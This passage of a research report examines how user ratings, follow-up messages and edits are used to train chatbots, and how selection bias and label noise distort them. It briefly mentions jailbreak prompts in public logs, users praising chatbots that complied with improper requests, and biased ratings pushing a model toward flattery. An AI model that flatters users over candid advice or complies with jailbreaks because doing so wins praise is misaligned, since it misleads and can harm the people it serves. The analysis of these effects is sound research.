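|---|---|---|---|
| Why people came | Free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | To try and compare models | Ordinary consumer use |
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Common requests | Help with writing, 62% | Coding and software | Practical guidance, 29%; writing, 24%; seeking information, 24% (mid-2025) |
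| Programming | 7% | Largest group of topics | 4% |

These categories come from different classifiers, so small gaps mean little, but large ones are more likely to be real. A developer who samples prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M trains the policy on a far larger share of coding requests than ChatGPT's consumers make, and one who samples from WildChat trains it on a larger share of writing requests. Some of the difference is due to changes in usage over time. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, perhaps because programmers moved to specialised tools.

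The users changed as well. In ChatGPT's first months, about 80% of active users with a recognisably gendered first name had a typically masculine one. By June 2025, the figure was 48%. The two public logs began in the earlier period. Neither records gender, but a training recipe that still uses prompts from 2023 may rely on requests from early adopters.

Random sampling of conversations gives heavy users more influence, because people count in proportion to how much they use the chatbot. In WildChat, 211 users sent a single jailbreak prompt, a text meant to make the model ignore its restrictions, 3,903 times. The expanded log, WildChat-4.8M, has bigger distortions. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in traffic late in the period and used only conversations from before September 2024. An earlier filtering step had removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, an average of more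 than 200 per address. Ouyang and colleagues limited the influence of heavy users with their cap of 200 prompts per customer. For part of their analysis, Chatterji and colleagues took at most six messages from each user, which brings a sample closer to weighting each person equally.

### Who presses the button?

Ratings add another filter, because most people who read a reply don't rate it. Selection bias arises when those who do rate differ from the rest. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply that satisfies 80% of them. If 1% of the 800 satisfied readers and 5% of the 200 dissatisfied readers rate it, the reply gets 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive. The figure would still be 44% with a million readers, so collecting more ratings does not remove the bias.

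Write h for the share of readers who are happy with a reply, u for the chance that a happy reader presses thumbs-up, and d for the chance that an unhappy one presses thumbs-down. Then

positive ratings / negative ratings = [h / (1 − h)] × (u / d)

The developer wants to know the first factor, and the second distorts it. In the example, u/d is one fifth, so 4 happy readers for every unhappy one produce 0.8 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down.

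This doesn't change which of two replies is rated higher if u/d is the same for both. A second reply that satisfies 90% of readers would get 9 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, or 64% positive. The ratings widen the gap between the replies from 10 percentage points to 20, but the better reply still ranks first. Training can even remove the distortion. The classifier's score for a reply is the logarithm of the predicted odds of a thumbs-up, so selection adds log(u/d) to it. If that amount is the same for every reply to a prompt, it cancels out when the policy trains on the score. u/d can therefore differ between prompts, for example because people complain more readily about tax advice than about poems, without making the policy worse at either.

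Ratings can misrank replies when a feature of the reply affects who bothers to rate. A third reply might satisfy only 70% of readers but be so courteous that just 2% of the unhappy ones press thumbs-down. It would get 7 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, or 54% positive, and rank above the reply that satisfied 80%. A policy trained on these ratings would learn courtesy at the expense of usefulness. A/B tests have the same weakness, because a new version can change how eager people are to rate even when random assignment makes the two groups of users alike.

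On ChatGPT, unlike in the worked example, praise is far more common than complaint. Chatterji and colleagues found that 86% of the ratings on about 60,000 replies were thumbs-up. They included only replies after which the user sent another message, so people who pressed thumbs-down and left are missing. Even without that gap, the percentage would not measure how satisfied users were, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may not be equally likely to rate. A chatbot that satisfies 60% of users would get about 86% thumbs-up if the satisfied ones were about four times as likely to rate, as would one that satisfies 95% if the dissatisfied ones were about three times as likely.

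### Reweighting by the chance of rating

Inverse probability weighting, a standard statistical correction, counts each rating in inverse proportion to its chance of being given. In the first example, each thumbs-up had a 1% chance, so it counts 100 times, and each thumbs-down had a 5% chance, so it counts 20 times. The 8 thumbs-up then represent 800 people and the 10 thumbs-down represent 200, which restores the true figure of 80%.

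To correct for uneven rating rates, a company needs to know how likely satisfied and dissatisfied readers are to rate a reply. It can't calculate this from its logs, because it doesn't know how the people who didn't rate felt. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply, 8 press thumbs-up, 10 press thumbs-down and 982 do nothing. If h is the share of readers who were satisfied, u is the chance that a satisfied reader presses thumbs-up, and d is the chance that a dissatisfied reader presses thumbs-down, then h × u is 0.8% and (1 − h) × d is 1%. These two equations have three unknowns, so more than one answer fits. Satisfaction could be 80%, with u at 1% and d at 5%, or 50%, with u at 1.6% and d at 2%.

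A developer can estimate how a user's chance of rating a response varies with recorded factors such as country, topic, conversation length and how often the user has rated before. Weighting each rating by the inverse of that chance would stop groups that rate often from dominating, but it would remove the whole bias only if happy and unhappy users within each group were equally likely to rate. Asking a random sample of users for ratings leaves less bias, although some will ignore the request. Large weights also make the result unstable, because a rating from someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving it counts a thousand times, even if it was a misclick. Developers can cap the weights, but this lets some of the bias back in.

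Meta used a different procedure when it oversampled hearts. This gave the classifier more positive examples to learn from, but those examples came from the same people.

### Do different people prefer different replies?

Over-representation matters more when groups disagree. Suppose 10% of users give 60% of the ratings, and that they choose the longer of two replies 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. The longer reply would win 35% of comparisons if all users rated equally often, but it wins 60% of the comparisons actually collected. Showing two replies side by side does not remove this bias, because it comes from which users give the ratings.

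The InstructGPT project offers some evidence that preferences carry over from one set of raters to another. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the excluded group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the small gap is weak evidence that preferences carry over to users who differ in country, age or values. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that broader groups needed more study.

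*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, to make such differences visible. The team recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from a range of countries, including samples chosen to match the census in the UK and the US. Each person filled in a survey about their background and the behaviour they wanted from a chatbot. The team gave no guidelines on what a good reply looks like and focused on value-laden and culturally controversial subjects, where it expected people to disagree. It noted that opinions vary more on subjective matters than on objective ones. An unbalanced group of raters is therefore less likely to distort a reward for working code than a reward for replies about religion or family life.

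PRISM's participants were recruited to give ratings, so the dataset can show how groups differ in their judgements but not which groups use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in an app. Chatterji and colleagues break down ChatGPT messages by users' age, occupation and first name, but they do not give this breakdown for the people who rated replies. To correct for demographic imbalance, a developer would need data from the same users on both which groups rate replies and how their judgements differ.

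## Can a user's next message serve as feedback?

Most people who read a reply never rate it, but many of them write back. Someone who answers "no, I meant the other file" has judged the reply, and a company that keeps conversations already has that judgement on record. Before training on these messages, a developer has to work out whether the user was judging the reply or just asking for something else.

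### Signals that ignore the content

The simplest signals require no understanding of the message. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried several on 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot for casual conversation, gave to real users from August 2022 to January 2023. For each signal, they labelled every reply good or bad according to what the user did next, such as whether they wrote at least 20 words, and trained a classifier to predict that label from the conversation so far.

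BlenderBot's weights stayed the same. The model generated 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the highest-scoring one. Crowdworkers compared these picks with BlenderBot's usual replies, and GPT-3.5 checked both for unwanted behaviour. In the table, the margin is the share of comparisons the picks won minus the share they lost.

| What counted as a good sign | Margin | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
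|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual BlenderBot replies | – | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| The user replied at all | −1 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12 | 46% | 17% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words, positive in tone | +6.5 | 41% | 9.5% | 6% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |

When Pang and colleagues selected replies that kept users writing, the chatbot became no more popular and was more often controversial and unfriendly. They suspect that these replies provoked people into answering. Long user messages were a better sign of a good reply, but they can also be tirades, and selecting for them also made the chatbot unfriendly more often. Selecting for joyful user messages halved the share of controversial replies, though the team warned that avoiding controversy could also mean avoiding serious subjects such as injustice. Only the gains in popularity from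 selecting for long messages and for joyful ones were statistically significant at the 5% level. The team also tried to use the length of the rest of the conversation, but could not train a classifier that predicted it well.

### Five kinds of feedback

A year later, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked at what users write. They counted a message as feedback if some part of it referred to the chatbot's last reply, and distinguished five kinds:

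- **Praise:** the user thanks the chatbot or confirms that it did well.
- **Rephrasing:** the user repeats or rewords the request, as if starting again.
- **Pointing out an error with a correction:** the user adds what was wrong or how to fix it, as in "No, I wanted...".
- **Pointing out an error without a correction:** the user writes only something like "That's incorrect".
- **Asking for clarification:** the user asks for something the reply should have included, or asks whether it is right.

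They treated everything except praise as negative, but considered a request for clarification only mildly negative because it suggests the reply was heading in the right direction.

Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a week in Iceland, and the chatbot lists summer clothes. The user writes "No, I'm going in March", which points out an error and corrects it. The next list includes a winter coat but also a tent, and the user writes "That's still not right", which points out an error without correcting it. After another poor attempt, the user rephrases the request as "Packing list, one week in Iceland, March, staying in hotels". The new list is good, and the user asks "Will those boots do for a glacier walk?", which could be a request for clarification or a new question. The last message, "Great, thanks. Do I need a visa?", combines praise with a new request. Of these five messages, the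 first three count as negative feedback, and so does the question about boots if it is a request for clarification, although the user ended up with a good list.

Human annotators also find these boundaries hard to draw. In one real conversation, a user asked a chatbot how it worked and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?" Don-Yehiya and colleagues had counted the second message as a new request. Their automatic detector marked it as a request for clarification, and they conceded that this label was also reasonable.

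### How often do users give it?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log from a site where people try out chatbots, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. Of these, 37 were rephrasings, 31 pointed out an error (18 of them with a correction), 24 asked for clarification and 9 were praise. All 223 conversations had at least one follow-up message, but only about a third of the full log did, so a developer can't learn anything about most of the replies in the log from this method.

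Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, the log of a free chatbot. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a labelling error. More than half of the labelled messages contained feedback, most of it negative. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards.

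These shares are higher than in ordinary use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations, and the WildChat ones had about six labelled messages each, while the average WildChat conversation has two or three user turns. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives a broader count, using GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat's million conversations. About 27% were opening messages, 40% were new requests, 27% were further attempts at a request with some feedback, 5% were repeated requests with nothing added, and 1% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were attempts to get a better answer. Satisfied users have probably left by then, so long conversations over-represent people who are still struggling.

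Feedback in users' next messages is much more negative than feedback from the thumbs buttons. In the ChatGPT sample that Chatterji and colleagues studied, 86% of ratings were positive. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' detector found about 15 negative messages for every positive one. They point out that correcting a chatbot helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it is less useful.

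### Can software detect it?

No company can label millions of conversations by hand, so developers would need a language model to find the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Mixtral, an open model, against their own labels. It marked 134 passages as feedback, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. It assigned the right category of feedback in only 38 cases. When they removed the five categories from the instructions and asked only for signs of satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched a human label. It often picked out the user's opening request, which comes before there is any reply to judge.

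Liu and colleagues wrote better instructions, with worked examples, for GPT-4o-mini. When it had to label every message in their 109 conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. It was right about whether a message contained feedback 42% of the time. Calling every message feedback would have been right 67% of the time, by the team's own counts. Human annotators did much better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

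Some of these mistakes are random and would cancel out over many conversations, but others could systematically bias the dataset. For example, if a detector recognises "thank you" more easily than a dry "ok, that works", the replies it marks as praised will come mainly from conversations with effusive users.

### What do users praise?

Even a perfect detector of praise would pick up praise for replies that a developer does not want to encourage. Liu and colleagues investigated why prompts whose replies users praised were slightly more toxic than average, and found users thanking chatbots for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these prompts came from jailbreak attempts in which users encouraged the model to produce more harmful content. Praised LMSYS prompts averaged 0.18 on a quality rubric that rewards specific, demanding requests, compared with 0.31 for random LMSYS prompts.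 In WildChat, praised prompts scored slightly higher than random ones, perhaps because users were thanking the chatbot for handling a difficult task.

Refusals did not explain users' complaints. They made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, and were about equally rare among praised, criticised and randomly chosen replies. A developer who trains on praise may therefore get a more compliant model even though few users complain about refusals.

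### Training on praise and complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the largest model, Mistral-7B, beat its original version 78% of the time. The original was a plain text predictor, which almost any chat data would improve. Fine-tuning it on the same number of random replies from the chat log gave a 75% win rate, also against the original, so choosing praised replies added about three percentage points. Using KTO to add negative examples, drawn from messages that pointed out errors, raised the win rate to 79%.

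Liu and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They also trained on praised and criticised replies with KTO, which uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative. For comparison, they tried to use the content of the complaints by having GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs, write new replies to prompts that had led to complaints. It wrote them either without seeing the complaint or after seeing both the complaint and the original reply. They also had it answer randomly chosen prompts, to measure how much of any gain came from copying a better model. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 20,000 conversations for each version.

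The table shows the results for WildChat data. GPT-4 graded the answers on both tests, MT-Bench and WildBench. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the test. WildBench uses real requests that are longer and harder, and the results here cover 500 of them.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
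| Praised and criticised replies (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to criticised prompts, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies to criticised prompts, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

KTO helped Mistral, which had little prior chat training, but barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. With LMSYS data, it helped Mistral less and hurt Vicuna's WildBench score more. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores in the table, but on WildBench it did worse than hiding the complaint and left Vicuna below its starting point. LMSYS data gave the same pattern on WildBench, while on MT-Bench the complaint helped Vicuna slightly and made no difference to Mistral. Random prompts worked best on WildBench in every case, though with LMSYS data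 their lead over criticised prompts with the complaint hidden was tiny, so a developer with access to a better model would have done well on WildBench without using the feedback.

### When a follow-up adds a wish

The user who wrote "No, I'm going in March" had not mentioned March before, so the summer list was a reasonable answer to the original request. Liu and colleagues describe a user who sees a plot and writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" A detector counts this as negative feedback, but it may come from someone who likes the plot and wants to finish it.

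Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for an Iceland packing list, and it gives them all a summer list. The list suits 900 of them, who leave without replying. The other 100 write back that they are going in March. Only those 100 conversations produce training examples, and all of them count against the summer list. Training only on whether each reply is positive or negative makes the summer list less likely, even for the majority it suits. Training on answers rewritten to address the complaint teaches the model to suggest winter clothes to everyone who asks about Iceland. The best response to the original request might be to ask when the user is travelling, but neither method would teach that.

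Liu and colleagues' comparisons support this explanation. They used a reward model to choose between two versions of a GPT-4o-mini reply, one written with the user's complaint in view and one without. When the reward model was given only the original request, the version that took account of the complaint won 19% of the time on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. The replies that took account of the complaint therefore suited the user's later request much better than the original one. But they still won less than half the time, so added wishes cannot be the only problem. Some complaints may have been too vague to help.

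Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. This could explain the gap between the two tests, because WildBench requests tend to state clearly what the user wants. They also consider the simpler possibility that learning from complaints helps with easy tasks but not hard ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also suggested treating the chatbot's reply after a rephrasing as better than the one before it, and training on the pair. This assumes the second reply improved on the first. In Liu and colleagues' data, which covered all kinds of negative feedback, the reward model scored the second reply higher 58% of the time on LMSYS and 74% on WildChat, even when the scoring took the complaint into account.

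### Rewriting replies and filtering the results

Jin and colleagues got better results from real users' messages. They took follow-ups in which WildChat users tried again with feedback, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, rewrite the original reply to address that feedback. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored lower than the original, and used a second filter to remove low-quality examples. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the rewrites. They also gave the model a short summary of each user's preferences, drawn from that person's earlier conversations, so that it could learn to connect a style of reply with a type of user.

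The most useful comparison is with a model that went through the same process but rewrote replies without seeing the earlier reply or the feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, the feedback raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 34.7% to 35.2%, and on Arena-Hard it raised the score from 50.0 to 51.2. The difference was larger on a test built from 100 WildChat users' own later conversations, in which OpenAI's o3 model judged which reply each user would prefer. The win rate against the original ChatGPT reply rose from 46.3% to 52.0%, and from 47.3% to 54.9% when the models also received a summary of the user's preferences. The feedback therefore helped most when the test took account of the user and conversation it came from.

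Ten people also compared replies without knowing which model wrote them and preferred the trained model's to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time. They did not compare the trained model with the version trained without feedback, so their votes don't show how much the users' complaints contributed.

To avoid training on OpenAI's output, the team kept the users' messages in the training data but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama. A user's complaint could therefore refer to a mistake that the new reply did not contain.

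The team's second method made less use of the next message. The model generated 64 replies to a prompt, and a reward model ranked them using a summary of the user's preferences. This brought the AlpacaEval win rate to 77.9%, but the same method reached 77.0% without any information about the user, so nearly all of the gain came from the reward model.

### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a detector, a reward model and a rewrite. Their method, a form of self-distillation, relies on the fact that a chatbot often gives a better answer once it has read the user's complaint. They show the model the original request together with the follow-up, and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the reply it is learning from:

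score of a word = log p(word | request, follow-up, earlier words) − log p(word | request, earlier words)

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely when the model sees only the request. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the model originally had a 40% chance of continuing after "YES", but only a 5% chance once it had seen the complaint. The score is log(0.05/0.4), or about −2.1, so training discourages the extra words but can do so without discouraging "YES". A thumbs-down or a KTO label would count against the whole reply.

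The team trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations with signs of feedback. In these conversations, real users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not to the models being trained. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts, and two Olmo models improved by about a point or less on most tests. When the team instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies, its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 18.9%, so the gains did not come from copying GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

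In the team's examples, an unrelated follow-up such as "What is 27*4?" after a request for an email hardly changed the scores, so the model learned almost nothing from it. Follow-ups that relate to the reply are harder to handle. When a user asks for a more formal draft, the method penalises informal words like "Hey", and the model writes more formally the next time someone wants help with a work email. That suits the user who asked, but if the model serves everyone, it also affects people who were happy with "Hey".

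Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore also tested whether the method could adapt a model to one person. They used Qwen3-8B both to simulate a user who liked concise, casual summaries and to judge the results. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

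### Learning from edits

People who use a chatbot to draft emails or code often fix the draft themselves. An edit gives a developer more information than a complaint because it contains text the user was willing to use. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from edits. The model can learn to imitate the edited version, to prefer it to the original draft, or to reduce the amount of editing users do.

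They tested the first two on summaries and emails, using a language model to play a user with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopaedia articles. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy all the relevant preferences, while a "weak" one dealt with only a few at a time. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much editing its drafts needed from a strong user, relative to their length.

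For summaries, the untrained model scored about 0.95, where lower is better. Training it to imitate a strong user's edits cut the score to 0.54, but imitating a weak user's edits hardly helped, at 0.93. A partly corrected draft is better than the original but still a poor example to copy. Training the model to prefer the edited version lowered the score to 0.83 with the weak user's edits but raised it to 1.08 with the strong user's. Combining the two methods reduced it to 0.21 with the strong user's edits and 0.36 with the weak user's. For emails, preference training alone did at least as well as the combination. Some trained models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and the team cut off the repetition before measuring.

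*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that learned from edits without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 guessed the preference behind each edit, stored it as a short description such as "bullet points", and added it to the prompt for similar documents later. The system's drafts needed less editing than those from the alternatives tested, and a user could read and correct the descriptions. Gao and colleagues preferred this approach to fine-tuning a model for each user because fine-tuning would be expensive and could undo the safety testing done before release. But GPT-4 also simulated the users, and Gao and colleagues list a study with human users as future work. Real users may leave a mediocre draft as it is because they are in a hurry, or rewrite a good one because their plans have changed.

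### Why results differ

Filtering explains much of the difference. Without the reward model's quality checks, Jin and colleagues' gain on the test built from users' own conversations fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method depended less on filtering. When they replaced the WildFeedback selection with random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, but by 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and it got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. Liu and colleagues relied on a weak detector and did not check whether each rewrite was better than the reply it replaced. But if a reward model discards every rewrite it scores below the original, a user's feedback can influence the chatbot only when the reward model scores the rewrite at least as high.

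Studies with simulated users also use more accurate feedback. Jin and colleagues had no real conversations about difficult maths, so they simulated users who pointed out the faulty step in a wrong solution with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Human annotators had already marked the errors, so these comments were far more reliable than a typical user's complaint. Training on 10,000 such examples raised Llama's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

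Real users often can't explain what is wrong. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, said they knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it in a way the model understood. Some started again instead of correcting the chatbot, which in a log can look like a user who got an answer and left.

The number of users matters as well as the quality of what they write. Jin and colleagues compared training data from 1,268 people with a dataset of about the same size from just 10, and the data from the larger group produced the better model. With only ten people, a few personal habits can shape much of the data. In a larger group, a preference held by one user in a thousand has little effect on the model, but one shared by many dissatisfied users can still influence it.

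## When does user feedback shift a model, and when is it only noise?

Users can mislabel a reply because they click carelessly or because they like flattery, but these errors affect training differently. Careless clicks are random label noise, unrelated to what a reply says, so they tend to cancel out over many ratings. A fondness for flattery is a systematic bias that favours the same kind of reply every time, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

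### Two kinds of error in one comparison

Suppose users ask a chatbot to assess their business plans, and it shows each user two replies. The candid one warns that the money will run out within a year, and the agreeable one calls the plan promising. On reflection, 55% of users would prefer the candid reply.

Now suppose a fifth of the labels flip at random, because people misclick or choose without reading. Out of every 100 votes, the candid reply keeps 44 of its 55 and gains 9 of the other 45, so it wins 53%. If p is the share of users who prefer a reply and e is the share of labels that flip, then

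recorded share = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

Random label flips move the share of labels favoring the candid reply closer to 50%, from 55% to 53% in this example, but they can't push it below 50% unless more than half of all labels flip.

Suppose instead that nobody misclicks, but a fifth of raters always choose the agreeable reply, whatever they would prefer on reflection. If the rest split 55 to 45 as before, the candid reply wins only 44% of the time (80% of 55%), so the agreeable reply comes out ahead. If s is the share of raters who always choose the agreeable reply, and p is the share of the rest who choose the candid one, the candid reply wins (1 − s) × p of the time. This falls below half once s exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 9% when p is 55% and 29% when p is 70%. A bias is therefore most likely to change the outcome where users are closely divided.

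More ratings help against the random flips but not against the one-sided raters. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured share, is about √(0.25/n) for n ratings, or 5 percentage points for 100 ratings and 0.5 points for 10,000. With the random flips, the candid reply loses about one in four samples of 100 ratings and almost no samples of 10,000. With the one-sided raters, it wins about one in ten samples of 100. With 10,000 ratings, its 44% share is 12 standard errors below half, so the extra data makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

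A rater's mood can add noise to feedback or bias it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that stress among raters acts as noise if its effects are independent and centred on what people would otherwise prefer. If the stress persists and pushes many judgements the same way, averaging does not remove its effect. Their paper is about paid annotators and proposes ways to look for such shifts, but reports no experiments.

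Developers can correct for random flips if they can estimate how common they are. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to train reward models with this correction. For shares, the correction means solving the formula above for p, so (0.53 − 0.2) / 0.6 recovers the true 55%. But the same correction makes a systematic bias worse. It turns the 44% from the one-sided raters into 40%, because it treats the agreeable reply's lead as real and partly hidden by noise.

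### How much random noise can training take?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, deliberately added noise to preference data to test its effect on training. They treated a large reward model's preferences between pairs of replies as the correct labels, then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They used DPO to train small language models on this data to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations, and counted how often a model's reply after training beat its reply before training.

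When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it made the models worse. Gao, Alon and Metzler put the usual share of wrong labels in preference data at 20% to 40%, so ordinary datasets can be close to the level where additional noise does much more damage.

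The damage may accelerate because randomly flipping a share e of the labels multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, and the number of ratings needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. Compared with no flips, a developer needs about 3 times as many ratings when 20% of labels flip, 6 times as many at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Other experiments found similar losses. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), accuracy at identifying the preferred reply fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark on which guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 80.4% with random noise in a quarter of the labels, 75.7% with noise in half, 72.2% with noise in three quarters, and 53.2% when all the labels were random. Accuracy on safety judgements mostly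 stayed high, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell more.

The same paper found that systematic shifts in how raters used the scale made almost no difference, presumably because an error that affects all replies alike cancels out.

### When random noise does harm

A company may have a million ratings but only a dozen about beekeeping, too few for mistakes to cancel out. Mistakes may not fully cancel out in large datasets either. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a noise model that flipped 33.6% of the labels. The reward models still improved with more data, but less regularly than with clean labels, and the team suspects that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Reward models can also memorise wrong labels, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from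 Noisy Preference* (2026) warns, and reinforcement learning then amplifies the errors.

Ratings may also share an error. For example, an outage might annoy thousands of users on the same afternoon. If each pair of ratings has a correlation of 0.01, then 10,000 ratings carry about as much information as 99 independent ones, and the standard error is 5 points instead of 0.5.

Noise that varies with the prompt is harder to deal with. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If 40% of labels flip on business plans and none on coding questions, the candid reply to a business plan wins 51% of comparisons instead of 55%, and its lead in the reward model's score shrinks to a fifth of what it would be without the flips. A slight preference for longer or warmer replies could then decide which reply scores higher.

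Feedback that looks noisy on difficult prompts may also be biased. Suppose users nearly always notice a factual error in an answer to an easy question, but on hard questions they can't tell which reply is right, and 60% choose the friendlier one. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward accuracy on easy questions and friendliness on hard ones, where users most need accuracy.

### How training enlarges a small lean

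Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reply that wins a share p of comparisons with another reply scores log[p / (1 − p)] higher than the other reply in the reward model. The table applies this to the business-plan example. It assumes that the reference model gives the agreeable reply 10% of the time, that the KL penalty strength β is 0.1, and that user ratings are the only reward.

| Who rates | Candid reply wins | Its lead in score | Agreeable replies after training |
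|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on reflection | 55% | +0.20 | 1.5% |
| A fifth of labels flip at random | 53% | +0.12 | 3.2% |
| A fifth of raters always choose the agreeable reply | 44% | −0.24 | 55% |

Random noise hardly matters here, since the chatbot still becomes more candid. The one-sided raters shifted the vote by only 11 points, but they make the chatbot agreeable more than half the time.

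When user ratings are only one of several rewards, let w be the weight on them and b the bonus that they give to flattery. The odds of a flattering reply (its probability divided by the probability of all other replies) then change as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(w × b / β)

Meta gave its reward for hearts two weights, 0.1 and 0.3. With β at 0.1 and a bonus of 1, the lower weight gives an exponent of 1, which raises the probability of a flattering reply from 10% to about 23%. The higher weight gives an exponent of 3, which raises it to about 69%. A bonus of 1 is a strong lean, equivalent to the flattering reply winning 73% of comparisons. With the 0.24 lead from the table, the probability would rise to about 12% at the lower weight and 19% at the higher one.

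The calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of reply, all replies of one kind get the same score, the other rewards are equal for both kinds, and training reaches the exact optimum. The last assumption probably makes the figures too high. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how much a reward model rewarded features such as headings and lists, and measured how a small language model responded. After 200 training steps, its use of these features had changed only about a quarter as much as the exact optimum implies, and longer runs levelled off before reaching it. If the weight of 0.3 had a quarter of its calculated effect on the exponent, flattery would rise from 10% to 19%.

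The direction of the change was much easier to predict than its size. Before the runs, Wang, Zhang and colleagues sampled replies from the model and forecast the change in each feature from whether it tended to occur in replies whose reward had gone up. In 20 cases the forecast direction was the same for all six starting models, and it was correct in all 20.

### Four conditions for a shift

User ratings shift a model's behaviour only if their errors are biased in the same direction on average and that bias correlates with a feature the model can produce. The ratings must also have enough weight relative to the KL penalty and not be offset by an equally strong opposing reward.

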